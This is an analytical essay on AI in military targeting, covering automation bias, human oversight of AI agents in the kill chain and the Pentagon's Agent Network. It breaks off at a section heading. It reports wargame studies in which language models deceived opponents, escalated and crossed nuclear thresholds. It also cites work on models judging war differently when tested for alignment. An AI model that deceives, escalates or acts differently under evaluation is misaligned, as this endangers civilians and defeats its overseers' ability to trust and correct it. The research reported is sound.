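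Armed forces use a lot of AI even though war suits it badly. Lindsay's explanation is that no war is completely disorderly. Armies write doctrine, follow standard procedures and fill in forms, and even enemies may share infrastructure and some rules. AI works best in the most orderly parts of war, which are those that most resemble peace. So although AI was supposed to produce fast, decisive wars, armed forces that want more from it must first add bureaucracy to make more of their work orderly.

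Before a military bombs a warehouse, the target goes through databases, reviews, lists and approvals, and software can process all of that paperwork. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) describe targeting as turning war "from battle to bureaucracy". They worry that an efficient process can stop describing the enemy accurately. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces sent out Human Terrain Teams to gather knowledge about local culture. That knowledge was hard to quantify, and by their account the military largely set it aside and went back to remote surveillance and targeting. If that is typical, making war orderly enough for AI may mean leaving out knowledge that is hard to record as data.

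Drones at the front are a partial exception to Lindsay's pattern. In a March 2026 essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he mentions drones that use AI to find their targets because jamming has cut the link to the operator. AI is useful here because the surroundings are chaotic, but its task is narrow. It only has to recognize a target in a place where somebody has sent the drone.

Lindsay expects reliance on AI to create two problems, both familiar from his work with Goldfarb. The first is complexity that nobody can manage. He describes military software as a tangle of many loops, not the single loop implied by the phrase "human in the loop". If each of the 179 data sources that fed Maven in 2024 changed its format once a year, somebody would have to deal with a change about every two days. Secrecy makes this harder, because the person who could fix a fault may not have permission to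 see the data. Defence and intelligence organizations still struggle to combine their scattered data, according to RUSI.

Attempts to manage this complexity can also add to it. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde quote the military historian Martin van Creveld, who described how armed forces adopted computers to handle a growing mass of information, which the computers then greatly increased. Language models might break this cycle by reading the material, or they might make it worse, since they can write reports faster than any staff officer.

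The second problem is drawn-out, limited conflict. Lindsay sees war as a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. A force that fights with machines shows that it can kill but reveals little about whether it would accept losses of its own. Its opponent may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places where the machines are not in use, or holding out. AI could then make battles quicker to win but the war longer, with civilians suffering much of the harm. Lindsay also expects AI to be very useful for repression, because an authoritarian government has both the surveillance data and a firmly agreed goal of staying in power.

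Iran's conduct in 2026 looks like the response Lindsay predicted. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said Iran chose at the outset not to fight a conventional war, which it knew it would lose. It used thousands of cheap drones, apparently without AI, to wage an economic war. Its targets included an Amazon data centre. But weak states avoided their enemies' strengths long before AI existed, and Iran would have had good reason to do the same against any superior air force.

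### AI as collective expertise

In *Digital Targeting* (2024), Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, describes this institutional work inside the headquarters of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps ran American support for Ukraine from Wiesbaden, Germany, in 2022. Two successive commanders had seen special forces use data to hunt insurgents in earlier wars. They brought in civilian chief technology officers, one of whom had worked at the oil company Exxon, and set up a data cell of civilians and soldiers. The corps still lacked the skills to prepare all the data or write the algorithms, so it relied on Palantir, which adapted software from the campaign against Islamic State.

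King thinks this system probably helped Ukraine locate the command post where a strike reportedly wounded Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior general, in May 2022. Much of the evidence is secret, so King reconstructed the process from interviews and published accounts.

His other case is a public health operation in November 2020, when the British Army sent about 2,000 soldiers to help test the people of Liverpool for COVID-19. The National Health Service was unwilling to share its data with the army until a brigadier and a professor of public health developed a close working relationship. The brigade's mapping cell, two people in their twenties, then found that the first test sites had favoured "the worried well and the affluent". It combined sewage samples, health records and walking distances to find better sites in poorer districts, and the soldiers learned to use gyms and community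 centres that residents already visited. The case is stronger evidence about data than about AI, because the brigade did not routinely use machine learning.

In *AI, Automation, and War*, King describes AI as a manifestation of collective human expertise. People build the models, prepare the data and reorganize headquarters to use the results. Many of them work for private companies, and King thinks that scholars who worry about killer robots have paid too little attention to the civilian contractors who now take part in the process that leads to a strike.

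King is right that the machine does not act alone, but his account makes it easy to find human control everywhere. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that he mentions automation bias only once and never applies it to his own cases. People show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice because they check it too little. King regards even commanders' deference to AI as a collective human choice, and in a sense it is, since people bought the system and decided how far to rely on it. But a thousand people can contribute to a targeting system without any of them checking whether a particular warehouse is full of grain.

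### Lindsay's forecast after Iran

In 2023 Lindsay wrote that war "at machine speed" was just ten years away, "and it always will be". Less than three years later, AI supported a large American air campaign against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials saw Maven's speed in selecting and reselecting targets as a distinct advantage in combat. Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, a Newcastle University scholar of war and law, saying that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought".

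Most readers in 2023 would have taken Lindsay's line as a warning not to expect AI at the centre of a major war any time soon, and that forecast was wrong. The line may still be true if read literally. Software produced recommendations at machine speed, but crews still had to fly the missions, and Iran's economic campaign did not move at that speed.

Lindsay's March 2026 essay explains the campaign as the result of decades of trial and error. He traces this history from SAGE, an air-defence computer project of the 1950s, through Igloo White, which gathered intelligence into a central computer to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes, to the special forces raids of the war on terror. Over those decades the US military learned to gather intelligence from many sources, analyze targets, coordinate its services and assess bomb damage. Anthropic's language model Claude, which the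 military used with Maven in Iran, was only a few years old, but the military already knew how to do all this when it adopted the model. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) also describes the campaign as the latest step in a long effort to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

Lindsay thinks that organizations, much more than technology, determine whether decision support succeeds or fails. He applies this explanation to the failures of Igloo White, which Vietnamese decoys often fooled, and to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from intelligence mistakes.

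The history of Maven gives him some support. Drew Cukor, who first ran the project, thought it would take twenty years to remake the US military around AI, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Central Command was using Maven in a war about nine years after the project began, which is slow for the software industry but quick by Cukor's estimate.

Lindsay's emphasis has shifted. In 2023 he expected military AI to disappoint because it needs institutions, and in 2026 he used that same need to explain its success. These views are consistent if the air campaign against Iran was an unusually orderly kind of war. It probably was on the American side, because a very experienced targeting organization was attacking an opponent that had given up the conventional fight.

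### What would count against him

A theory that attributes every success and failure to organizations is hard to test. King notes that Israel failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, even though it had one of the most data-rich armed forces in the world and a warning from Egypt. Lindsay could reply that the organization failed. He might well be right, but the same reply would fit almost any disaster.

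The best test of Lindsay's theory would be to give the same software to two armed forces, one with a practised targeting staff and one without. If the inexperienced force made equally accurate decisions within a few months, decades of organization would matter much less than he thinks. It would also count against his theory if a force cut the people who maintain its data and check its targets without becoming less accurate, or if a system stayed accurate in an unfamiliar war after the enemy had changed its habits.

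Each test has to measure accuracy, because even a badly run organization can strike quickly. It also has to measure the people and the software together. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should judge AI by how well it fits into a team of people and machines, not only by the model's reliability. The public record from Iran helps little here, because it concerns one very experienced force and contains far more about pace than accuracy.

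Ukraine comes closest to a real test of Lindsay's point about decades of preparation. By December 2022, according to a Washington Post account that King quotes, Ukrainians in Kyiv were finding targets with a version of Palantir's software. They lacked the Americans' decades of practice and were fighting the largest land war in Europe since 1945. But NATO staff at a command post outside the country used a bigger version of the system to process secret intelligence and send enemy locations to Ukraine. A country at war seems able to borrow institutions from its allies and suppliers much faster than it can build them. This weakens Lindsay's point, but not his claim that somebody must have done the preparation.

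AI that did the institutional work itself would pose the hardest challenge to Lindsay's theory, which assumes that people will clean the data, reconcile the formats, repair the software and argue about the goals. AI can already do much of the first three. If it did them reliably in wartime, an armed force could manage with far fewer of the people on whom his argument depends. Arguing about goals is harder to hand over because, although software can draft a limit on expected civilian deaths, the limit has no authority until an institution adopts it.

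## Whether AI agents can take over judgment

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, people set the machine's task and weigh its answer. An AI agent can do part of both jobs. An agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans steps, uses tools and pursues a goal with little human direction. A commander can give it an aim in ordinary English, and the agent works out what to look for, which sensors to use and when it has found enough.

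Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and PRIO, argued in April 2026 that some of these agents leave people too little to decide. The "kill chain" in the title of her paper, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is the military term for the steps between finding a target and striking it. She accepts many uses of AI in war, but objects to agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle when lives are at stake, because of the same features that make them good at the work.

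### Four useful features

A headquarters may receive hundreds of feeds from dozens of sensor types, and these often contradict one another. With older software, a programmer had to specify in advance what mattered, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. An AI agent can take the initiative and send another drone when the first picture is poor. It can interpret material that has no fixed format, and might detect that drone video, a patrol's report and an intercepted fuel request imply different numbers of trucks. It pursues goals by breaking an order, such as controlling the air over one sector, into smaller tasks and reordering them when a new radar track appears. It also has a memory, and may raise the threat level of a quiet sector because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush.

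Davidovic argues that each feature moves authority from people to software. An agent with initiative decides whether the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person. Its interpretations are hard to inspect. When it breaks a goal into parts, it reinterprets what the commander meant. Because it has memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

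### The hostage in the truck

In Davidovic's example, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to find out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. Taken with the rest of her account, the example involves at least seven choices before the commander sees anything:

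1. The agent settles which vehicles count as "these trucks", and whether a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38 come from one truck or two.
2. It picks the sign to look for, here blue cloth rather than, say, the number of guards.
3. It sends drones to look again, which means they stop watching something else.
4. It decides how much each sighting is worth and which ones to discard.
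5. It consults its memory. If tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent color last time, it may accept a weaker match.
6. It stops searching, or asks a person for help.
7. It writes the answer, and leaves out whatever it considers unimportant.

These choices can matter more than the commander's own threshold. Suppose the hostage is equally likely to be in any of six trucks, and a camera is four times as likely to show blue on a truck if the hostage is in it. Three independent sightings of blue on one truck raise its probability to 93 percent. But if all three cameras saw the same scrap of cloth from much the same angle, they are worth about one sighting, and the probability is only 44 percent. A commander who would storm the truck at 90 percent acts in the first case and waits in the second, without knowing that the agent's treatment of the cameras made the difference.

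Most of the list is still prediction, as Goldfarb and Lindsay could argue. Whether three sightings are independent, for example, is a question of fact. But deciding when to stop searching depends on how bad it would be to storm the wrong truck compared with letting the right one escape, and sending a drone away from the river bridges involves a view of what the bridges are worth. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme a person supplies those values, but here the agent does, whether or not anyone meant it to.

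A commander could try to take those choices back by ordering the agent to report nothing below 95 percent and to leave the bridge drones alone. Davidovic objects that a language model would still have to interpret the orders. She is right about vague orders, but ordinary code can block commands to a particular drone, and she recommends keeping parts of the controlling software outside the language model's control. Her claim that the risk probably can't be mitigated therefore looks too strong, at least for initiative.

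Human staffs also make choices that their commander never sees. If the commander had given the same order to an intelligence section, its analysts would have chosen which signs to use and which sightings to discard. But a captain in that section can explain afterwards why she trusted a particular camera, and she is accountable for that choice.

### Objections to Davidovic's argument

Davidovic thinks human judgment must at least form part of an ordinary explanation of what happened. She agrees that people needn't decide every step, and some people would say their judgment enters earlier, when developers build and test the agent. International drafts on autonomous weapons ask only for "context-appropriate" judgment and control, and many governments accept that some of it can come before deployment. But if an agent has since revised its sub-goals and built up new memories, neither the developers'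 intentions nor the commander's may explain why it picked one truck over another.

She takes more seriously the suggestion that people could supervise agents while they work. Real supervision would satisfy some of those who want humans involved. But no person could follow so many steps in real time, so the supervisors would need AI to help them. They would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, which takes different training, and they would learn little about the truck.

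Even when a person makes the final decision to strike, their approval can contribute little. Davidovic illustrates this with a story about a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the missing video explains the mistake. Many legal systems require the police to disclose evidence that helps the suspect. Although Davidovic doesn't draw this remedy from the story, a military could likewise require an agent to show the evidence against its own answer. The agent would still choose what counted as evidence.

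Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces and many industries already use such agents in some form. She leaves open whether a better world would ban them. She first wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't work, because this "window dressing" distracts them from other protections. Those include new testing methods, such as trials in real-world conditions and trials of people and agents together, and stronger technical limits on what agents can do. She would also set a maximum distance between human judgment and the outcome, depending on whether that judgment is meant to protect safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions.

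### What the Pentagon has fielded

When Davidovic wrote, it was unclear how far armed forces had gone. She knew of no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the defense company Anduril, had a language model at its core, and she relied partly on the Pentagon's stated plans.

The most important of these is the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memo from the defense secretary dated January 9. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects" and requires users to give a first demonstration of each within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memo tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. It also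 calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and lets a monthly board waive requirements that are not in statute.

Agent Network launched on June 25, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and keeps human judgment at the center of every targeting decision.

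That assurance would distinguish Agent Network from an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't answer Davidovic's objection. If agents scan all the time, nobody has to ask a question first, and the software picks which developments deserve a commander's attention. The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but doesn't say how much of the underlying evidence a commander will see or how much time anyone will have to examine it.

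Other agents have spread faster. Pentagon staff can build their own, and made more than 100,000 in five weeks for jobs such as analyzing images and drafting reports, according to an unnamed source cited in the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). Most are probably harmless office tools, but Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an intelligence security official who described keeping track of them all as a major challenge, and reports that governing every one will be nearly impossible. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the Army's cyber command has mapped out an entire network-protection team made up of agents.

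There is little good evidence that agents improve military work. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams using agents finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups and did it at least as well. The claim comes from promotional material for an e-book by the AI company Scale AI and doesn't name the organization that ran the test. Even if the figure is right, it applies to planning teams that had time to read what the agents wrote.

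### Judging a machine nobody can see into

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel Wood and Andrew Rebera are more hopeful about the person who receives the machine's answer. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), they accept that users often can't see how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, but argue that people of good character and long experience can still use it responsibly if they know enough about what it can do.

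One argument against AI agents taking over judgment is that people notice morally important things without looking for them. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, who is a lawful target, but miss the significance of his bathing. A human observer may hesitate. No list made in advance could include every such fact.

But the observer has to see the soldier. In another of Wood and Rebera's examples, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an officer checks the footage, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. She can catch the error because she sees the footage herself. In the hostage case, the agent points the commander to a truck and gives him a probability and some reasons. He sees anything else the cameras recorded only if the agent passes it on. So their answer works well for software that flags things in a video, but less well for agents that decide which video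 anyone watches.

Wood and Rebera also think that people can judge the machine itself. An experienced operator gets to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. This seems right as a description of skilled work, but the operator needs time with the same system. Under the Pentagon's strategy, a new model could replace the familiar one within a month of being released. Wood and Rebera themselves observe that models retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing them.

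Their practical advice starts from the idea that judgment is a finite resource, which fatigue and stress use up. A commander should leave an opaque system switched off unless she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions ahead and neither simpler software nor other people could take on the work. If she ends the day with plenty of judgment left, she has delegated too much. In their example, a commander can handle the current threat herself but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might then hand over some of the intelligence analysis, or let a system shoot down incoming missiles by itself.

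Agent Network reverses this default because its agents scan constantly. The advice itself is also flawed, because a commander who plans to finish the day with almost no judgment left has no reserve for a surprise, and tired people are poor judges of how tired they are. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to withdraw the authority to use a system from anyone unfit to have it, which can work if the superior is less exhausted.

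They also argue that AI systems can't have this moral sensitivity because nobody can reduce it to rules. If it could be codified, they say, somebody would probably have put it into the software. That argument applies to software that follows written rules, but language models learn from examples, as people largely do, and one of them might well remark that the soldier is taking a bath. Experiments are needed to find out how well such models judge.

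### Language models in simulated crises

Most of these experiments concern crises between governments rather than single targets. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used simulations meant for training people and gave several language models the same briefings and options as the human participants. In each round, a model chose an action and justified it. The researchers then measured how often the models made the same choices as the participants, how severe their choices were compared with the participants', and how far the models agreed with one another. This method measures resemblance carefully, but a model that copied every mistake the participants made would score perfectly on agreement.

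In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another 2024 experiment, in which five models played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

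Newer models reasoned better but were not much more conciliatory. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises totalling more than 300 turns. They used deception and reasoned about what their opponents believed. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, whereas both leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made concessions.

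Models differ widely in the quality of their battlefield decisions. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that the leading commercial models kept a decision-quality score above 0.65 even in very complex scenarios, while small models, which can run on equipment in the field, fell below 0.25 in all but the simplest ones. Scores dropped substantially in cities, where it is hard to tell who is fighting, and models often abandoned military doctrine when facing an overwhelmingly stronger enemy. This suggests that a unit cut off by jamming and relying on a small local model would get the worst advice in cities, where civilians are most at risk.

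These results are a warning about the quality of AI judgment, but they don't establish a permanent limit. Newer models have since replaced the three in Payne's games, and nobody knows the correct move in an imaginary nuclear crisis. The tests may also misrepresent how models behave in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) implies that a reassuring test result may not carry over to a real headquarters. But a Belfer Center essay argues that agents could improve war planning by reducing groupthink and the wish to please superiors, which are both failings of human staffs.

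None of the experiments could show that a machine should have authority, because the researchers gave the models authority when they designed the game. The models played heads of government, but nobody had elected them or could hold them to account, and that would still be true if they played better. Davidovic's argument doesn't depend on the models playing badly either. She assumes that agents will outperform older software and objects to what people lose as a result.

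### If machines judge better than officers

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Compagnoni (2023) imagines an AI far beyond human ability. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought armies needed commanders with a gift for making good enough decisions because chance and poor information dominated war. Compagnoni suggests that a machine with almost perfect knowledge would make that gift largely unnecessary and human approval "a constraint and a weakness". Two such machines might even calculate who would win and agree not to fight. He also sees a darker possibility, in which each side expects a relentless attack and prepares an equally relentless response, leaving politicians with less influence once the war has started.

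The question becomes practical well before that point, as soon as a machine is somewhat better than officers at one task. Suppose officers working alone would mistake a civilian building for a military one in 8 percent of strikes, and a machine in 3 percent. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of its war with Iran. At that scale, insisting on the officers' judgment would mean 650 more mistaken strikes. Anyone who wants people to keep making these identifications would have to justify those additional mistakes to the families in the buildings. Wood and colleagues cite a defense of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions, and this case would be a good candidate for such deference.

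The case for deferring to a machine is strong when somebody can check its answers. By honestly investigating enough past strikes, an armed force could learn whether a machine identifies rocket stores better than people do. It couldn't learn in the same way whether six civilian deaths are too many for destroying one store. A machine that is "better" at that question gives answers closer to somebody's values, and somebody has to decide whose. An adviser who has been right many times deserves a careful hearing, but that record doesn't give the adviser authority to decide. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that software can take over the tasks of a human role, but that responsibility for those tasks has to pass to another person.

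Human judgment should probably stay central in setting values and limits, even if machines become better at identifying targets. Choosing between human and machine judgment for individual strikes is harder than average error rates suggest. A model used by every command can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas the mistakes of individual officers vary. A model that is wrong in 3 percent of cases overall might be wrong in 40 percent of cases in a town unlike any it was tested on. An officer who is worse on average could still notice that the town is different, but only if she sees the raw footage, has kept up the skill of reading it, and has the authority to stop the strikes.

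## How well people review a machine's recommendations

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendation can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias may lead her to approve a strike on a grain store that the software has wrongly labelled a rocket store. Algorithm aversion may lead her to reject a correct recommendation to strike rockets because it came from software, and those rockets may later hit bridges.

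Good reviewers stop a machine's wrong recommendations and pass its right ones. How often they reject recommendations doesn't show whether they do this well, because a reviewer can stop every wrong recommendation by rejecting everything, or pass every right one by approving everything, without checking any of them. Researchers can measure reviewers' skill only when they know which recommendations were right, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but rare in a war.

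### Why rare errors are hard to catch

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong directions, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Someone who approves a strike on the grain store makes an error of commission. Someone who misses the families carrying sacks out of it because the software monitoring the drone video raised no alarm makes an error of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since they leave nothing on the screen to review.

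People can become worse at catching software's mistakes as the software becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a reliable system takes effort and seldom turns up an error. An analyst who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time will see about five errors a day. If the system is wrong once in a thousand times, she will see one about every 20 working days, and may have stopped checking for errors by then.

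Even people who know a system well can stop paying close attention to it. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the feature. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with messages and calls.

Frequent false alarms, like near-perfect accuracy, can lead people to stop checking a machine's output. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, describes a medical machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators learned to press a key and carry on, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

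The clearest military case is the Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues blame the Army's habits as much as the software. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. That reputation was better than the system deserved. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a timing error in that war stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, although specialists already knew of the fault and had written a fix.

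In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The crews could have refused, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

The best direct measurement of automation bias in future officers is the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin. They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

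Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, and in most rounds then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The description also said whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

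The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could always work out the answer from the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, as the study counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

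The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all rounds, including those where the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. For the higher figures, the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The higher figures are the better measure of what happens when a reviewer gets a bad recommendation, but they are less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians.

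The 45 percent figures probably overstate how often both groups rejected good advice. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, would have come with right advice. If cadets had rejected it in 229 of those, they would have insisted on a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten, although they had scored 77 percent during practice. More likely, most of them already had the right answer, so they agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

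The finding that the cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians is better supported. The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Skill at the task doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, which remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. That adjustment matters because the civilians averaged 52 percent in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

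The study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They earned a little course credit, and no lives depended on their choices. The samples are also three years apart, and many people first used a language model during that time. The researchers think the gap matters little because recognizing a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about AI.

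A bigger problem for applying the results to targeting is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's users see a yellow box already around the possible target. A person who starts from the machine's answer may find it harder to form an independent one, so the experiment could understate automation bias in a real headquarters. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

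### Soldiers who trust people more

People can also trust a machine's recommendations too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel whether to approve strikes. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially where many civilians might die.

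*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, complains that legal scholars have repeated the fear that people will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also warns against reading too much into a single study.

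His complaint is fair, but the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people and did not test whether either deserved it. Participants might have approved too many of the strikes recommended by both sources, and only a few more of those recommended by humans. Adding detail makes people treat the two sources alike, which helps only if the software is about as reliable as the officers.

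The cadets, by contrast, treated AI and human advisers almost identically. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a judgment about a wing shape doesn't put civilians' lives at risk. Neither experiment reproduced the conditions behind the Patriot shootdowns, in which crews were trained by rote and used a system with a record of success. A person who is wary of a system at first can become less so after six months without a visible mistake.

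Officers of higher rank also say they are wary of AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI used in a large war. The descriptions differed in features such as the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and who regulated the system. The officers then rated their trust in the AI, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

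Civilian deaths affected trust the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. International regulation also raised trust. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

These answers are evidence against the idea that officers uncritically defer to machines, but they measure attitudes, not behavior. An officer who sincerely reports distrusting AI can still approve its ninetieth recommendation of the night without opening the video. The president of Tesla presumably knew that drivers should watch the road, yet he failed to do so. Lushenko himself cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

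### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Writers on automation often cite the disaster, though they disagree about what went wrong.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator on the ship checked the airliner's identification signal but left his equipment trained on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He probably picked up the signal of a military plane on the ground, and he announced that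 the approaching aircraft was an F-14 fighter.

Another crew member then reported, with growing agitation, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The captain, who was busy with the gunboats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

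Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The crew had been warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

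When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis system supplied accurate altitude, speed and position, but people labeled the aircraft an "F-14". Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the Navy had never claimed that it could. The investigation therefore does not support two published accounts of the incident. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. An article from the Stanley Center says that Aegis wrongly identified a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

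The Vincennes crew therefore overlooked or misread correct data rather than rejecting a correct recommendation. Nobody weighed the altitude reading and decided against it. The air-warfare officer relied on people he knew, much as the Israeli participants preferred human intelligence, and the human report was wrong. Although the crew trusted some instruments too little, the original mistake began when an operator too readily trusted a stray electronic signal.

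How much the altitude mattered remains uncertain. The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computerized data. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled whether to fire, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Navy bought its software. Contractors worked from requirements fixed at the start, and sailors had little say until it was too late to change the design. He argues that this design made failure likely, though he doesn't deny that the crew made mistakes. The investigation partly supports him. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time, so even a crew that trusted Aegis completely would have had to look at another display.

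### Whether reviewers lose their skill

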